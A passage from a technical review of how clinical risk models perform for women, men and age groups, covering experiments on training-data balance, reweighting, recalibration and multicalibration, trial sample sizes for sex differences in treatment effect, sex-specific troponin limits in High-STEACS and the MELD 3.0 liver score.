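m = (b/ε) × ln(1 + 4 × 2^k × (1 − 2v)²)

where b measures the spread. Their derivation replaces one term with its largest possible value, which makes the minimum much too low. With b = 0.1 and ε = 0.002, the formula gives 80 patients per group, while an exact calculation gives about 4,000. A low minimum error therefore does not show that the test was reliable. The smallest observed gain was also only 0.0021, barely above the required 0.002.

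Although the outcome is yes or no, developers of clinical risk models can still benefit from a continuous measure by scoring the estimated risks instead of classifications. In the earlier example, the true risk is 3% in women and 5.5% in men, and a model without sex gives everyone 5%. At a threshold of 50%, models with and without sex both predict no event for anyone, so their classifications would be the same however many patients were tested. But adding sex reduces the average squared difference between estimated risk and outcome by (0.05 − 0.03)², or 0.0004, in women and by 0.000025 in men.

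An ordinary test at the 5% level would have an 80% chance of detecting the women's gain with about 1,800 women, of whom 54 would have the event. Detecting the men's gain would take about 51,000 men, because the model without sex is already almost right for them. Requiring proof of a benefit in every group would therefore keep sex out of the model in most studies, and women's risk estimates would stay two percentage points too high. For characteristics that doctors already know, it makes more sense to ask whether there is evidence of harm in any group, and to accept that some groups will gain very little.

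## Experiments on training data and on methods for small groups

If a model gives poor estimates for a group, researchers can train it on data from different patients, fit it differently or correct its estimates afterwards. Experiments can test each remedy by changing only one thing.

### Changing the share of women and men

*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment on training data. The researchers trained neural networks to recognise 14 diseases in chest X-rays, using training sets of 48,568 images, of which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% came from women. Both sexes had the same number of cases of each disease, and the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data.

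Networks trained only on images of one sex were less accurate for the other. Accuracy for a sex was also significantly lower when that sex supplied 25% of the training images than when it supplied 50%, but raising its share from 50% to 100% brought no significant gain.

Later work qualified this result. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) trained networks on datasets with 0%, 50% or 100% women, using one image per patient. For some diseases, the networks performed better on one sex at every ratio. In the dataset that Larrazabal and colleagues had mainly used, networks detected a collapsed lung more accurately in men even when all the training images came from women. In a second dataset, they detected it more accurately in women.

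A biological difference would probably have produced the same gap in both datasets, and cropping the breasts out of the images did not close the gap. For collapsed lungs, large gaps appeared only when Weng and colleagues tested networks on the first dataset, regardless of which dataset they had trained them on. This suggests a problem in the test data, such as wrong diagnoses, which more training images of women would not fix.

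*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) varied each group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. In chest X-rays, a network recognised fluid around the lungs equally well in older patients whether or not the final stage of training included any of them. In skin images, accuracy for one source of images dropped by almost 10% when that stage left the source out. Neither a small share of the original data nor poor initial results predicted whether a group would benefit from a larger share.

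A better predictor was how differently the network represents the groups internally. Take patients with the same diagnosis, and let ε be the distance between the two groups' representations, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If researchers retrain only the network's last layer on data with different group shares, Alloula and colleagues prove that

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

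With ε = 0.05 and no overall change, the limit is still ten percentage points, so the theorem is reassuring only when the groups overlap almost completely. When the researchers adapted two large pretrained X-ray models, balancing the data by sex or ethnicity had little effect, but balancing by the type or angle of X-ray raised accuracy by two to three points.

The training method may partly explain why Larrazabal and colleagues found a larger effect of sex. They trained whole networks, whereas Alloula and colleagues mostly retrained the last layer of networks that had already learned from both sexes. When Alloula and colleagues trained whole networks, each group's share of the training data mattered up to ten times as much.

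Results from patient records are less consistent. *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* compared training on equal and unequal numbers of women and men in two small datasets. For coronary artery disease, balanced data raised accuracy in women from 85% to 90% and cut the share of their cases that the models missed from 25% to 5%. For heart failure, balanced data lowered overall accuracy from 84% to 76% and accuracy in men from 85% to 74%.

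*Sex-specific machine learning classification models improve outcome prediction for abdominal aortic aneurysms* reports that using equal numbers of women and men raised the c-statistic by 0.06 to 0.27 in women, depending on the comparison, and by 0.03 to 0.08 in men. Balance alone is unlikely to explain a gain in both sexes. The researchers had also matched the men to the women by aneurysm size, which changed the mix of patients.

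A model can perform better on a group with less data than on a group with more. In *Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models (2024)*, patients aged 90 and over supplied 3% of the data and those aged 18 to 29 supplied 7%. One model's sensitivity was 51% in the oldest group and 18% in the youngest, and another model's was 71% and 37%, respectively.

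### Balance or numbers

When the total sample size is fixed, raising the share of women also raises their number, so these experiments can't show whether the share or the number matters. The precision formula for regression can separate the two, for example in the earlier model with a term for sex and eight other predictors that have the same distribution and effects in both sexes.

| Training data | Width of women's uncertainty intervals, compared with the first row |
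|---|---|
| 800 men, 200 women | – |
| 200 men, 200 women | 39% wider |
| 500 men, 500 women | 12% narrower |
| 1,600 men, 200 women | 15% narrower |
| 800 men, 500 women | 21% narrower |

Discarding data from 600 men balances the dataset but makes the estimates for women less precise, because the men's data also help to estimate the eight shared weights. Doubling the number of men makes the estimates for women more precise even though the dataset becomes less balanced, but adding 300 women increases precision most.

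The ranking can change if the predictors relate to the outcome differently in women than in men. Adding more men to the training data then shifts the shared weights towards the men's values, so the estimates for women become precise but biased. Balance between the sexes therefore matters mainly when they differ in ways that the model leaves out.

Elleaume, Vieira and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling*, varied the sample size and each group's share of the sample separately. Their models use data from up to 692 healthy people to estimate the normal range of brain measurements for a person's age and sex. The table gives the change in prediction error, in standard deviations.

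| Change in the training sample | Change in error |
|---|---|
| Larger sample (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale) | −0.43 |
| Ten women for every man | +0.08 |
| Ten men for every woman | +0.17 |
| Mostly older people | +0.59 |
| Mostly younger people | +1.32 |

Even a ratio of ten to one between the sexes mattered less than sample size, while a poor mix of ages mattered more, probably because the brain changes nonlinearly with age and a model trained on few older people has to extrapolate. The outcome is a measurement, as in the lung function example, so these sample sizes do not apply to models that predict rare events.

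### One model, interactions or separate models

The methods for helping a small group differ in how much data they need from the group itself.

| Method | What researchers do | Data needed from the group |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and age terms | Fit one model with a weight for each | Enough events to estimate the group's average risk |
| Interactions | Let selected predictors have different weights in the group | More events for each added weight |
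| Separate models | Fit every weight on the group alone | Enough events for a whole model |
| Shrinkage | Pull the group's own weights towards the shared ones | Some events, and an assumption about how much groups differ |
| Reweighting and worst-group training | Make errors in the group count for more | Enough events to avoid learning chance patterns |
| Recalibration | Correct the level or spread of the group's estimates | Enough events to measure the error |
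| Multicalibration | Correct estimates in every group and risk band where they are wrong | Enough events in each group and band |
| Transfer | Adapt a model built on a larger dataset | Fewer events, if the larger dataset is similar |
| Synthetic patients | Add artificial records to the training data | Enough real records to imitate |

Adding a term for sex corrects the average predicted risk for women, though in the sleep apnoea data terms for sex and age appeared to harm two groups. Interactions with sex allow predictors to have different effects in women, but each one reduces precision. In the example with 800 men and 200 women, one interaction with sex makes the women's intervals about 14% wider, and separate equations make them 86% wider. For a small group, it is therefore safer to include a few interactions that earlier studies support than to include all of them.

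Shrinkage is a compromise between shared and separate weights. The formula for shrinking O/E ratios also works for a predictor's weight. Suppose that the weight for smoking is 0.6 in all patients and 1.0 in women, with a standard error of 0.4, and that true weights typically differ between groups by 0.2. The women's own estimate then counts for

0.2² / (0.2² + 0.4²) = 20%

and their shrunken weight is 0.68. With ten times as many women, their own estimate would count for 71% and the weight would be 0.89. Software can do this for all weights at once by adding a penalty for each difference between the women's weights and the shared ones. As with O/E ratios, the result depends on the assumed size of the differences.

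Evidence on training separate models for each group is mixed. Afrose and Song report that customised models improved predictions of hospital death and cancer survival for minority groups. Their method also corrects for imbalances in the data, so the gain may not come from separating the groups. A larger comparison found little benefit from separate models.

### A comparison in 212,140 hospital patients

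Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, compared one ordinary model for all patients with four alternatives:

- a separate model for each group
- equal numbers from each group in every batch of training data
- an ordinary model with settings chosen for the best result in the worst-off group
- worst-group training, which gives more weight to groups with large errors

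The main test used Stanford records to predict death in hospital from information available at admission, and held back a quarter of the patients for testing. The table shows the ordinary model's c-statistic and the improvements from other methods, broken down by sex or age. The deaths listed are for the whole cohort.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | c-statistic | Improvement with another method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
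| Women | 120,677 | 1,950 | 0.85 | c-statistic up 0.007 (settings chosen for the worst-off group) |
| Men | 91,455 | 2,510 | 0.78 | None |
| 18–29 | 24,638 | 170 | 0.73 | Calibration error down 0.30 points (separate models) |
| 30–44 | 47,177 | 290 | 0.89 | Calibration error down 0.27 points (separate models); some gain in calibration or average error (settings chosen for the worst-off group) |
| 45–54 | 28,847 | 520 | 0.82 | None |
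| 55–64 | 37,717 | 950 | 0.82 | None |
| 65–74 | 38,555 | 1,120 | 0.79 | None |
| 75–89 | 35,206 | 1,440 | 0.73 | Calibration error down 0.37 points (worst-group training) |

Balanced batches did not help any sex or age group. Choosing settings for the worst-off group improved ranking in women, who already had the higher c-statistic, but not in men. With so many comparisons, some of the improvements may be due to chance.

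For the youngest patients, the gain from separate models is small in absolute terms but large relative to their risk. Their death rate was 0.69%, and the ordinary model's estimates were off by 0.63 percentage points on average. Separate models roughly halved this error. Whether the improvement matters depends on the decision, because both the estimates and the true risks are far below most thresholds for action.

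No method beat the ordinary model at predicting readmission within 30 days. Some methods improved overall calibration when predicting long hospital stays. In two intensive care datasets, with 21,139 and 30,680 patients, the ordinary model performed best overall and in nearly every group.

Pfohl and colleagues conclude that improving results for a group usually takes more patients from it or more informative predictors. They warn that their large datasets and flexible models could hide benefits that appear in small cohorts or with extreme imbalance. The smallest groups also had few events. About 43 of the youngest patients in the test data died, too few to rule out a moderate gain or loss in how well the models ranked patients by risk.

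### When extra weight makes groups worse off

Worst-group training repeats three steps. The researchers measure the average error in each group, increase the weight of groups with large errors, and update the model using the new weights. If q is a group's weight and L its average error, the usual rule is

new q ∝ q × exp(η × L)

where η sets how fast the weights change.

Log loss, the usual measure of error, is larger when events are more common. In the Stanford data, 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 89 died, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 44. A model that gave everyone their age group's average risk would have a log loss of 0.17 in the older group and 0.04 in the younger. The method would therefore give more weight to the older group even if the model were equally good for both.

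When Pfohl and colleagues applied the method to age groups, calibration and ranking became worse, mainly in younger patients. Both declined least with a version that first subtracts the part of the error due to the event rate. Calibration improved for the oldest group in one version.

Reweighting is simpler, because the weights are fixed in advance. With 800 men and 200 women, counting each woman four times gives both sexes equal influence. This makes the women's intervals about 16% wider than in an ordinary fit, compared with 39% when researchers discard 600 men, but reweighting reduces bias if the predictors work differently in women.

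Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, tested reweighting in a model that predicts death in intensive care, trained on 17,883 stays and tested on 4,400. At a threshold of 50%, reweighting brought the false-positive rate close to zero, and so nearly equal, in both sexes and in all ethnic and insurance groups. But sensitivity fell sharply in every group, so the model missed more deaths. Median sensitivity was about 15% to 45% across ethnic groups, while the other methods reached about 70% to 96%.

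Accuracy and the c-statistic remained high, so the reweighted model may rank patients well but give lower risk estimates. If so, a lower threshold would restore much of the sensitivity.

Al Noman and colleagues also retrained the last part of the network on equal numbers of patients from 30 groups defined by sex, ethnicity and insurance. This lowered the false-positive rate from about 31% to 23% in patients with Medicare and from 23% to 18% in the other insurance groups, while sensitivity stayed around 80% or higher. The risk estimates were still too high. Among White patients with an estimated risk of 50% or more, only about 29% died.

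Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity*, search for badly served groups instead of using fixed ones. Their method combines several models and uses characteristics such as sex to set each model's weight for each person. They tested it on law school, crime and census data.

The method reduced the error in the worst-off group in all three datasets compared with fair models that ignore the sensitive characteristics. Compared with an ordinary network that uses those characteristics, the better of the method's two versions reduced this error by 0.7% and 5% in two datasets and increased it by 2% in the third. The ordinary network is the more relevant comparison for clinical models because doctors already know a patient's sex and age.

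### Recalibration within a group

Recalibration leaves the model as it is and corrects its estimates. To recalibrate for women, researchers fit

logit(new risk) = α + β × LP

to women's outcomes, where LP is the old model's linear predictor. Intercept-only recalibration fixes β at 1 and changes only the level of the estimates. Estimating β as well also corrects estimates that are too extreme or too similar. Neither version changes how the model ranks women, as long as β is positive.

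In the earlier example of 2,000 women with an O/E ratio of 0.80, changing the intercept would lower a woman's estimated risk from 9% to about 7.2%. But the interval for the ratio runs from 0.69 to 0.93, so her real risk could be from about 6.2% to 8.4%, a range that includes the 7.5% threshold.

With few events, recalibration can do more harm than good. When events are uncommon, correcting the level of a group's estimates reduces the error on average only if

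|ln(true O/E)| > 1/√(events in the group)

With 20 events, a correction is justified only if the true ratio is below 0.80 or above 1.25. With 100 events, the ratio has to be below 0.90 or above 1.11. Correcting the slope takes more data. In a group of patients of the same age, correcting it with 20 events is justified only if the true slope is below about 0.7 or above 1.3.

*Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults* validated a model for falls in 32,410 adults under 66. To avoid overfitting, the study recalibrated the model once for everyone and used the result in all subgroups. However, a common correction cannot remove an error that affects only one group.

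In studies with enough data, recalibration clearly improved risk models but did not correct them fully. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* found that changing both the intercept and slope generally worked better than changing the intercept alone, overall and across patient groups. In *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations*, recalibrating the older US equations (PCE) improved calibration by sex and ethnicity in one Singapore cohort. In a second cohort, the recalibrated equations did better than the originals but still misestimated risk in Chinese men, Chinese women and Malay women.

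Published rates can sometimes replace patient-level data. Early in 2020, Israeli researchers had a model for severe infection but no patient-level data on covid-19 deaths. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* describes how they adjusted the model's estimates to match Chinese death rates by age and by sex, after correcting for differences in the make-up of the two populations. Because the rates were not broken down by age and sex together, the adjustment could not capture a difference between the sexes that changes with age.

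*Against reflexive recalibration* (2025) criticises researchers who correct estimates without asking why they were wrong. One example is the Framingham model, which overestimated risk in Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. Researchers replaced the model's average risk factors and event rate with local values but did not discuss why it had overestimated risk. The objection is strongest when doctors have missed events, because recalibration then fits the estimates to a count that is too low.

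### Multicalibration

Recalibrating by sex leaves errors in smaller groups, such as women over 75. Multicalibration corrects many overlapping groups with one procedure. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* describes a version with these steps:

1. List the groups, for example women, patients over 75, and women over 75.
2. Divide each group into bands of estimated risk, such as 0% to 10%.
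3. Find a band in which the average estimate differs from the observed rate by more than a tolerance, here one percentage point.
4. Adjust the estimates in that band and check all the bands again.
5. Stop when every band with at least 0.1% of the patients is within the tolerance.

Correcting a band that contains a share w of the patients and is wrong by d lowers the average squared error by w × d². This error cannot fall below zero, so the procedure must end.

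The tolerance and the minimum size both matter for small groups. A tolerance of one percentage point is reasonable for emergency admissions, which are common, but for young women with a cardiovascular risk of 1.5%, it would allow average estimates from 0.5% to 2.5%. A minimum size of 0.1% of the dataset can also be too low. In a dataset of 150,000 patients, it allows bands of 150, and if 20% of the patients in a band have the event, the observed rate has a standard error of more than three percentage points. The procedure would then often correct apparent errors that are due to chance.

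The largest clinical test used records from an Israeli health insurer. *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* (Barda, Yona and colleagues, 2021) applied a related procedure to the PCE in 1,021,041 patients and to FRAX, a fracture risk model, in 1,116,324. It defined groups by age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. The percentiles below come from the 2019 conference version, *Addressing Fairness in Prediction Models by Improving Subpopulation Calibration*. A ratio of 1.00 means that the numbers of observed and expected events are equal.

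| Calibration ratio | PCE before | PCE after | FRAX before | FRAX after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1.01 | – | 0.99 | – |
| 20th percentile of groups | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 80th percentile of groups | 1.49 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.03 |

Before the correction, the PCE were almost exactly right overall, but a fifth of the groups had ratios above 1.49 and another fifth had ratios below 0.81. The procedure cut the variance between groups by 98.8% for the PCE and 94.3% for FRAX. The overall c-statistic rose by 0.12% for the PCE and 0.31% for FRAX.

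These results provide little evidence about small groups. Barda and colleagues required at least 5,000 patients per group, according to the 2026 review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*. They built the correction on 70% of the patients and tested it on the rest, all from the same insurer. For the ratios in new patients to range only from 0.97 to 1.07, a typical group would need roughly 300 events or more, because with fewer events chance alone would spread them further.

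*Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* (Kapash, Barda and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the gains last when the population changes. The study used a simpler variant that corrects each group's average error. It built the correction in one population and tested it in others that differed in place, time or migration history. Across two experiments, the correction reduced the average calibration error between groups by 72% and the variance by 71%. The benefit was smaller than in Barda and colleagues' earlier data but still large.

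### Transfer from larger datasets

In transfer learning, researchers start with a model trained on a large dataset and adjust part of it using data from their own patients. In the brain study, models built from scratch needed about 200 healthy people for stable results. Models first trained on 42,747 people from UK Biobank did about as well with 50. How closely those people matched the patients in age still mattered, so 50 young people would not be enough to adapt a model for patients in their seventies.

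Pfohl and colleagues suggest that pretraining may help groups with little data, but it does not remove gaps by itself. The clinical language models that missed most cases in patients under 30 had also been pretrained on large collections of text.

Pretrained models also exist for coded health records and for ordinary tables of predictors. Such a model could need fewer local events to learn how predictors relate to risk. But to check whether its estimates for women are too high or too low overall, a hospital would still need as many events among women as with any other model. Errors in the original data can also carry over to the adapted model. If the original records missed heart attacks in women, the model may underestimate their risk until local data correct it.

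### Synthetic patients

Researchers can also enlarge a small group by adding artificial records. They train a generator on real patient records, use it to produce new records for the group, and fit the risk model to the real and artificial records together. Al Noman and colleagues describe one such method, FairPlay, which generates intensive care records for chosen combinations of demographic group and outcome.

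Synthetic records add no new observations. If a generator learns from 20 women with the event and produces 180 more, the standard formula would narrow the interval around an O/E ratio of 1.00 from 0.65–1.55 to 0.87–1.15. The real precision would still be that of 20 events, plus whatever the generator has learned from other groups. Synthetic records may therefore act as a form of shrinkage, but with assumptions that are harder to see. Testing the result requires data from real patients.

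Choosing which patients to add based on their outcome also distorts predicted risk. If 5% of women have the event and researchers add records of women who had it until they make up half the women in the training data, the odds rise from 1:19 to 1:1. A model fitted to these data would overestimate women's odds of the event by a factor of about 19, and the researchers would have to recalibrate it to the real event rate.

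### Changing only the recorded sex or age

Researchers test language models for bias by changing one detail in a patient's description and comparing the answers. *AI Symptom Checkers Show Sex Bias in Emergency Triage* (Yesil, 2026) reports an audit that varied the patient's sex in descriptions given to three consumer symptom checkers. For the same symptoms, the checkers recommended different levels of urgency and ranked the likely diagnoses differently for women and men. The audit used invented cases, so there were no real outcomes to show which answers were better.

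A 2026 study by Philip Jarrett and others in *npj Digital Medicine* compared AI models' answers with patients' outcomes. Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that the researchers took emergency records from two US hospitals and paired patients who looked equally ill on arrival, though only one in each pair later deteriorated. They asked several AI models whom to treat first, then added a detail to the record of the patient who deteriorated.

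Describing the patient as a frequent visitor changed the choice to their disadvantage in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance had no consistent harmful effect. The same study design would work for sex and age.

A model's advice can correctly change when only the recorded sex or age changes, because both predict risk. Suppose that 12% of men and 8% of women with the same symptoms are having a heart attack, and that patients need immediate tests if their risk is at least 10%. A correct model would then recommend immediate tests for the men but not for the women, and a model that gave both the same advice would be wrong for one group. With age, it would often be more worrying if the advice did not change.

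Even real outcomes can be misleading if doctors record them differently by sex. In the Edinburgh study of suspected heart attacks, the old test led to a diagnosis about 1.7 times as often in men as in women, while the newer test, which had separate limits for men and women, led to a diagnosis about equally often in both. A language model that treated men as twice as likely to be having a heart attack would look roughly right if compared with the old test's diagnoses, but badly wrong if compared with the newer test's.

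## Trials and revised scores: when different advice for a group is justified

Accurate risk estimates alone cannot show whether a group needs a different threshold or treatment, because that also depends on how treatment affects people in that group.

### Three claims and the changes they justify

Arguments for sex- or age-specific advice often mix three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Change it justifies |
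|---|---|---|
| The group's risk differs | Event rates in each group | None, if the model's estimates already reflect the difference |
| The model misjudges the group's risk | Calibration in the group, with complete outcome data | A new risk estimate |
| At the same risk, the treatment has different benefits or harms in the group | Trials that compare treatment effects between groups, and data on harms | A new threshold or a different treatment |

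In the earlier threshold example, with λ = 0.25 and h = 0.02, the drug is worthwhile at a risk of 8% or higher. If women have 1.5 times as many events as a model predicts, a woman's estimate of 6% should be corrected to 9%. This puts her above the threshold, and the threshold itself need not change.

Lowering the women's threshold to 5.3% would lead to the same recommendation. But doctors would still tell her that her risk is 6%, and the lower threshold would be wrong once someone corrected the model.

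If the drug prevents only an eighth of women's events, the threshold for treating them has to change to 16%. If it prevents none, no threshold justifies giving it to women, and they need another treatment.

### Why a trial needs four or sixteen times as many patients

Suppose that a trial assigns half of its N patients to a treatment and half to a control, and that the outcome has variance σ² in both arms. The estimated effect is the difference between two averages, each from N/2 patients, so its variance is

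σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N

If half the patients are women, the estimated effect in women has twice this variance, 8σ²/N, and so does the effect in men. The difference between the two effects has variance

8σ²/N + 8σ²/N = 16σ²/N

In a trial with equal numbers of women and men, the estimated difference in treatment effect between the sexes has four times the variance of the estimated overall effect. If the trial needs N patients to detect the overall effect, it needs 4N to detect a difference of the same size with the same power. Detecting a difference half that size takes 16N, because the standard error must halve again. If women make up a share f of the patients, the factor of four becomes 1/(f(1 − f)), which is 6.25 when a fifth of the patients are women.

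The table applies this to a treatment that lowers the risk of an event from 10% to 7.5%, with an 80% chance of detecting each effect.

| Effect to detect | Patients, half of them women | Patients, a fifth of them women |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reduction of 2.5 points | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Difference of 2.5 points between the sexes | 16,000 | 25,000 |
| Difference of 1.25 points between the sexes | 64,000 | 100,000 |

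A difference of 2.5 points is large. For example, the treatment might lower men's risk by 3.75 points and women's by only 1.25. A trial of 4,000 patients, half of them women, would have only a 29% chance of detecting this difference, and a 10% chance of detecting a difference of 1.25 points. If such a trial finds no difference, that is weak evidence that women and men respond alike.

The opposite mistake is to test the treatment separately in each sex and compare the results. If the treatment works equally well in both, each half of the trial has about a 51% chance of a significant result, so in about half of such trials the effect would be significant in only one sex. Only a direct test of the difference, called an interaction test, avoids this error.

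A separate threshold also requires a precise estimate of the treatment effect in the group. If the trial of 4,000 patients finds a 25% reduction in women, the 95% interval runs from almost 0% to 44%. With h = 0.02, the women's threshold could be as low as 4.5%, or so high that no woman would qualify. Even the interval for both sexes together, 8% to 39%, gives thresholds from 5% to 24%. Unless there is good evidence that the effect differs between the sexes, the overall estimate is the better guide for both.

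### ICEMAN and the PATH statement

In 2020, Stefan Schandelmaier and others published ICEMAN, a checklist for judging whether a difference in treatment effect between groups is credible. For a randomised trial, it has five core questions:

- Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference in advance?
- Does earlier evidence support the difference?
- Does the interaction test make chance an unlikely explanation?
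- Did the researchers test only a few characteristics, or allow for the number they tested?
- If the characteristic is continuous, such as age, did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs?

ICEMAN treats chance as a very likely explanation if the p-value of the interaction test is above 0.05, and as an unlikely one only if it is 0.005 or lower. A calculation supports this strictness. Suppose that one in ten of the differences tested is real, and that each test has a 29% chance of detecting a real difference at a limit of 0.05. At that limit, 61% of significant findings would be false, compared with 36% at a limit of 0.005.

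Groups can benefit by different amounts even if a treatment has the same relative effect in everyone. A drug that prevents a quarter of events lowers a risk of 4% by one percentage point and a risk of 20% by five. The PATH statement, which David Kent and others published in 2020, recommends analysing trials by baseline risk. Researchers divide the participants by predicted risk, preferably using a model developed on other data, and report the relative and absolute effects at each level. They can instead use a model in which the treatment effect depends on several characteristics, but it is more likely to pick up chance patterns. The statement advises caution with such models unless earlier evidence supports those differences in effect.

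Analysis by risk uses all the patients and tests one characteristic instead of many. It combines the effects of sex, age and other predictors, so one threshold for PREVENT estimates can lead to treatment at different ages in women and men. But it depends on calibration in each group. If women have 1.25 times as many events as a model predicts, the model underestimates the benefit of treating them by a fifth.

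### High-STEACS: a lower troponin limit for women

Trials of separate troponin limits for women and men test sex-specific decision limits most directly. Shah, Anand and colleagues (2018) report the main results of the first such trial, High-STEACS, in *High-sensitivity troponin in the evaluation of patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome*. The trial included 48,282 consecutive patients with suspected heart attacks or unstable angina at ten Scottish hospitals, and 47% of them were women.

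The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital eventually adopts the change, at a randomly assigned time. For at least six months, all ten hospitals used an older test with one limit for both sexes, 40 or 50 ng/L depending on the hospital. Five randomly chosen hospitals then switched to a more sensitive test, with limits of 16 ng/L for women and 34 ng/L for men, and the other five switched six months later. The laboratories ran both tests throughout but showed doctors only one result, so the researchers could identify the patients whom only the new test would detect, both before and after the switch.

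Lee, Ferry and colleagues (2019) analysed the same trial by sex in *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome*. Myocardial injury here means a troponin level above the new limit, whatever the cause.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 22,562 | 25,720 |
| Myocardial injury that the old test detected | 3,521 | 5,068 |
| Extra patients whom the new test detected | 1,470 (+42%) | 301 (+6%) |
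| Later heart attack or cardiovascular death within a year, patients with injury, before the switch | 18% | 18% |
| The same, after the switch | 17% | 15% |
| Adjusted hazard ratio, after against before | 1.11 (0.92–1.33) | 0.85 (0.71–1.01) |

Across both phases, 13% of the extra women had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular causes within a year, compared with 2% of women without myocardial injury. Yet showing doctors the new result did not measurably reduce these events. Among all 1,771 extra patients, 15% had such an event before the switch and 12% after it, but the odds ratio was 1.10 (0.75 to 1.61) after adjustment for the patients' characteristics, the hospital, the season and the time since the trial began. The fall in the raw figures may therefore reflect a general improvement over time, which can be mistaken for an effect of the change in a stepped-wedge trial because later patients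 are more likely to get the new test.

This result does not rule out a moderate benefit. The trial was designed to have a good chance of detecting a drop of 4.4 percentage points from an expected event rate of 13%, or about a third of events. But only 32% of the extra women with an agreed diagnosis had the main type of heart attack. Just over half had heart muscle damage without a heart attack, and no trials guide treatment for that condition. If every woman with the main type had received a treatment that prevents a quarter of events, and her risk was the same as the others', total events in this group would have fallen by only about 8%.

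Treatment also changed less than diagnosis. Among patients with myocardial injury, the share who had a procedure to open or bypass a blocked artery rose from 10% to 15% in women and from 26% to 34% in men. Different diagnoses explain part of the gap between women and men, but a gap remained among patients with the main type of heart attack. After the switch, 35% of the women and 57% of the men in this group had a procedure.

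By ICEMAN's criteria, the hazard ratios in the table are low-credibility evidence that the new limits helped men but not women. Such a difference would run against the argument for the trial, which was that doctors were missing heart attacks in women, and the published interaction test gave a p-value of 0.101. Treating the two published intervals as independent gives a p-value of about 0.04, at which chance is still a plausible explanation.

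Lee and colleagues also compared patients who received each treatment with those who did not. Artery procedures were associated with 49% lower odds of a later event in men but only 10% lower odds in women (interaction p < 0.001). The low p-value does not make the finding reliable, because doctors chose whom to treat. If they selected healthier men but sicker women, the procedures would appear to work better in men even if they worked equally well in both. This comparison therefore can't justify offering women fewer procedures.

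### The limit or the test?

High-STEACS introduced a new test and separate limits for women and men at the same time, so it cannot show the effect of separate limits alone. The new test with a single limit of 26 ng/L would have detected 901 of the 1,470 extra women. The lower limit for women added the other 569, or 39%. These 569 women had almost the same risk as the 901 (13.0% against 13.4%). This supports the lower limit as a marker of risk, but does not show whether detecting these women improves their health.

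Swedish results are similar. The review *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin* cites a study of 12,489 patients in the SWEDEHEART registry, in which sex-specific limits increased heart attack diagnoses by 11.5% in women and 9.8% in men. The hazard ratio for later cardiovascular events was 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03), so a modest benefit is possible but unproven. Sex-specific limits usually raise the limit for men, so the extra diagnoses in men suggest that this comparison also included a more sensitive test.

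CODE-MI, a Canadian trial, isolates the effect of the limit in 30 hospitals that already use high-sensitivity tests. At five-month intervals, randomly selected hospitals switch to a lower limit for women and keep the same limit for men, according to BiotechHunter's *Hs-cTn*, a copy of the trial's registry record. Planned enrolment is 24,000 patients. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Hs-cTn*, another copy, lists two-year outcomes that include death, heart attack, admission for heart failure and urgent artery procedures, as well as treatment and costs. The planned completion date was 31 March 2025, but in early 2026 the record still listed the trial as active and gave no results.

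Even CODE-MI may be too small to show whether using the female limit benefits women. In High-STEACS, only 2.5% of women had a result between the female limit and the single limit. If 13% of these women would otherwise have an event, and using the female limit prevents a quarter of those events, a trial would need about 3,000 women in this range for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. Finding them would mean testing about 120,000 women. CODE-MI's broader outcome and longer follow-up will produce more events per woman, and some of its tests may place more women in this range. But CODE-MI randomises hospitals instead of patients, which usually raises the number of women required.

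Four international and regional heart organisations did not wait for the results. In August 2026, their joint *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* made sex-specific limits part of the definition of myocardial injury (summarised in Nedungadi, 2026, *Top Things to Know*). According to HCPLive (2026), they made the change because myocardial injury in women is systematically under-recognised when uniform limits are used.

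A definition can reasonably change before a trial shows that the change improves outcomes, because its purpose is to classify patients consistently. As hospitals adopt the new definition, models fitted to older records may appear to underestimate women's risk, as in the Edinburgh example.

### MELD 3.0 and priority for liver transplants

MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease) uses blood tests to estimate the risk that a patient with liver failure will die within three months without a transplant. The US has ranked patients on its waiting list by this score since 2002. A patient's score matters only relative to other patients' scores, so raising one group's priority lowers everyone else's.

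One of the blood tests measures creatinine, a waste product that accumulates when the kidneys fail. Women have less creatinine than men with the same kidney function, so the older score underestimated their risk by up to 2.4 points. *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* cites large studies in which women on the list had 30% higher odds of death than men. A new version, MELD 3.0, took effect in the US in July 2023. It adds 1.33 points for every woman, includes another blood test (albumin), and limits the influence of very high creatinine.

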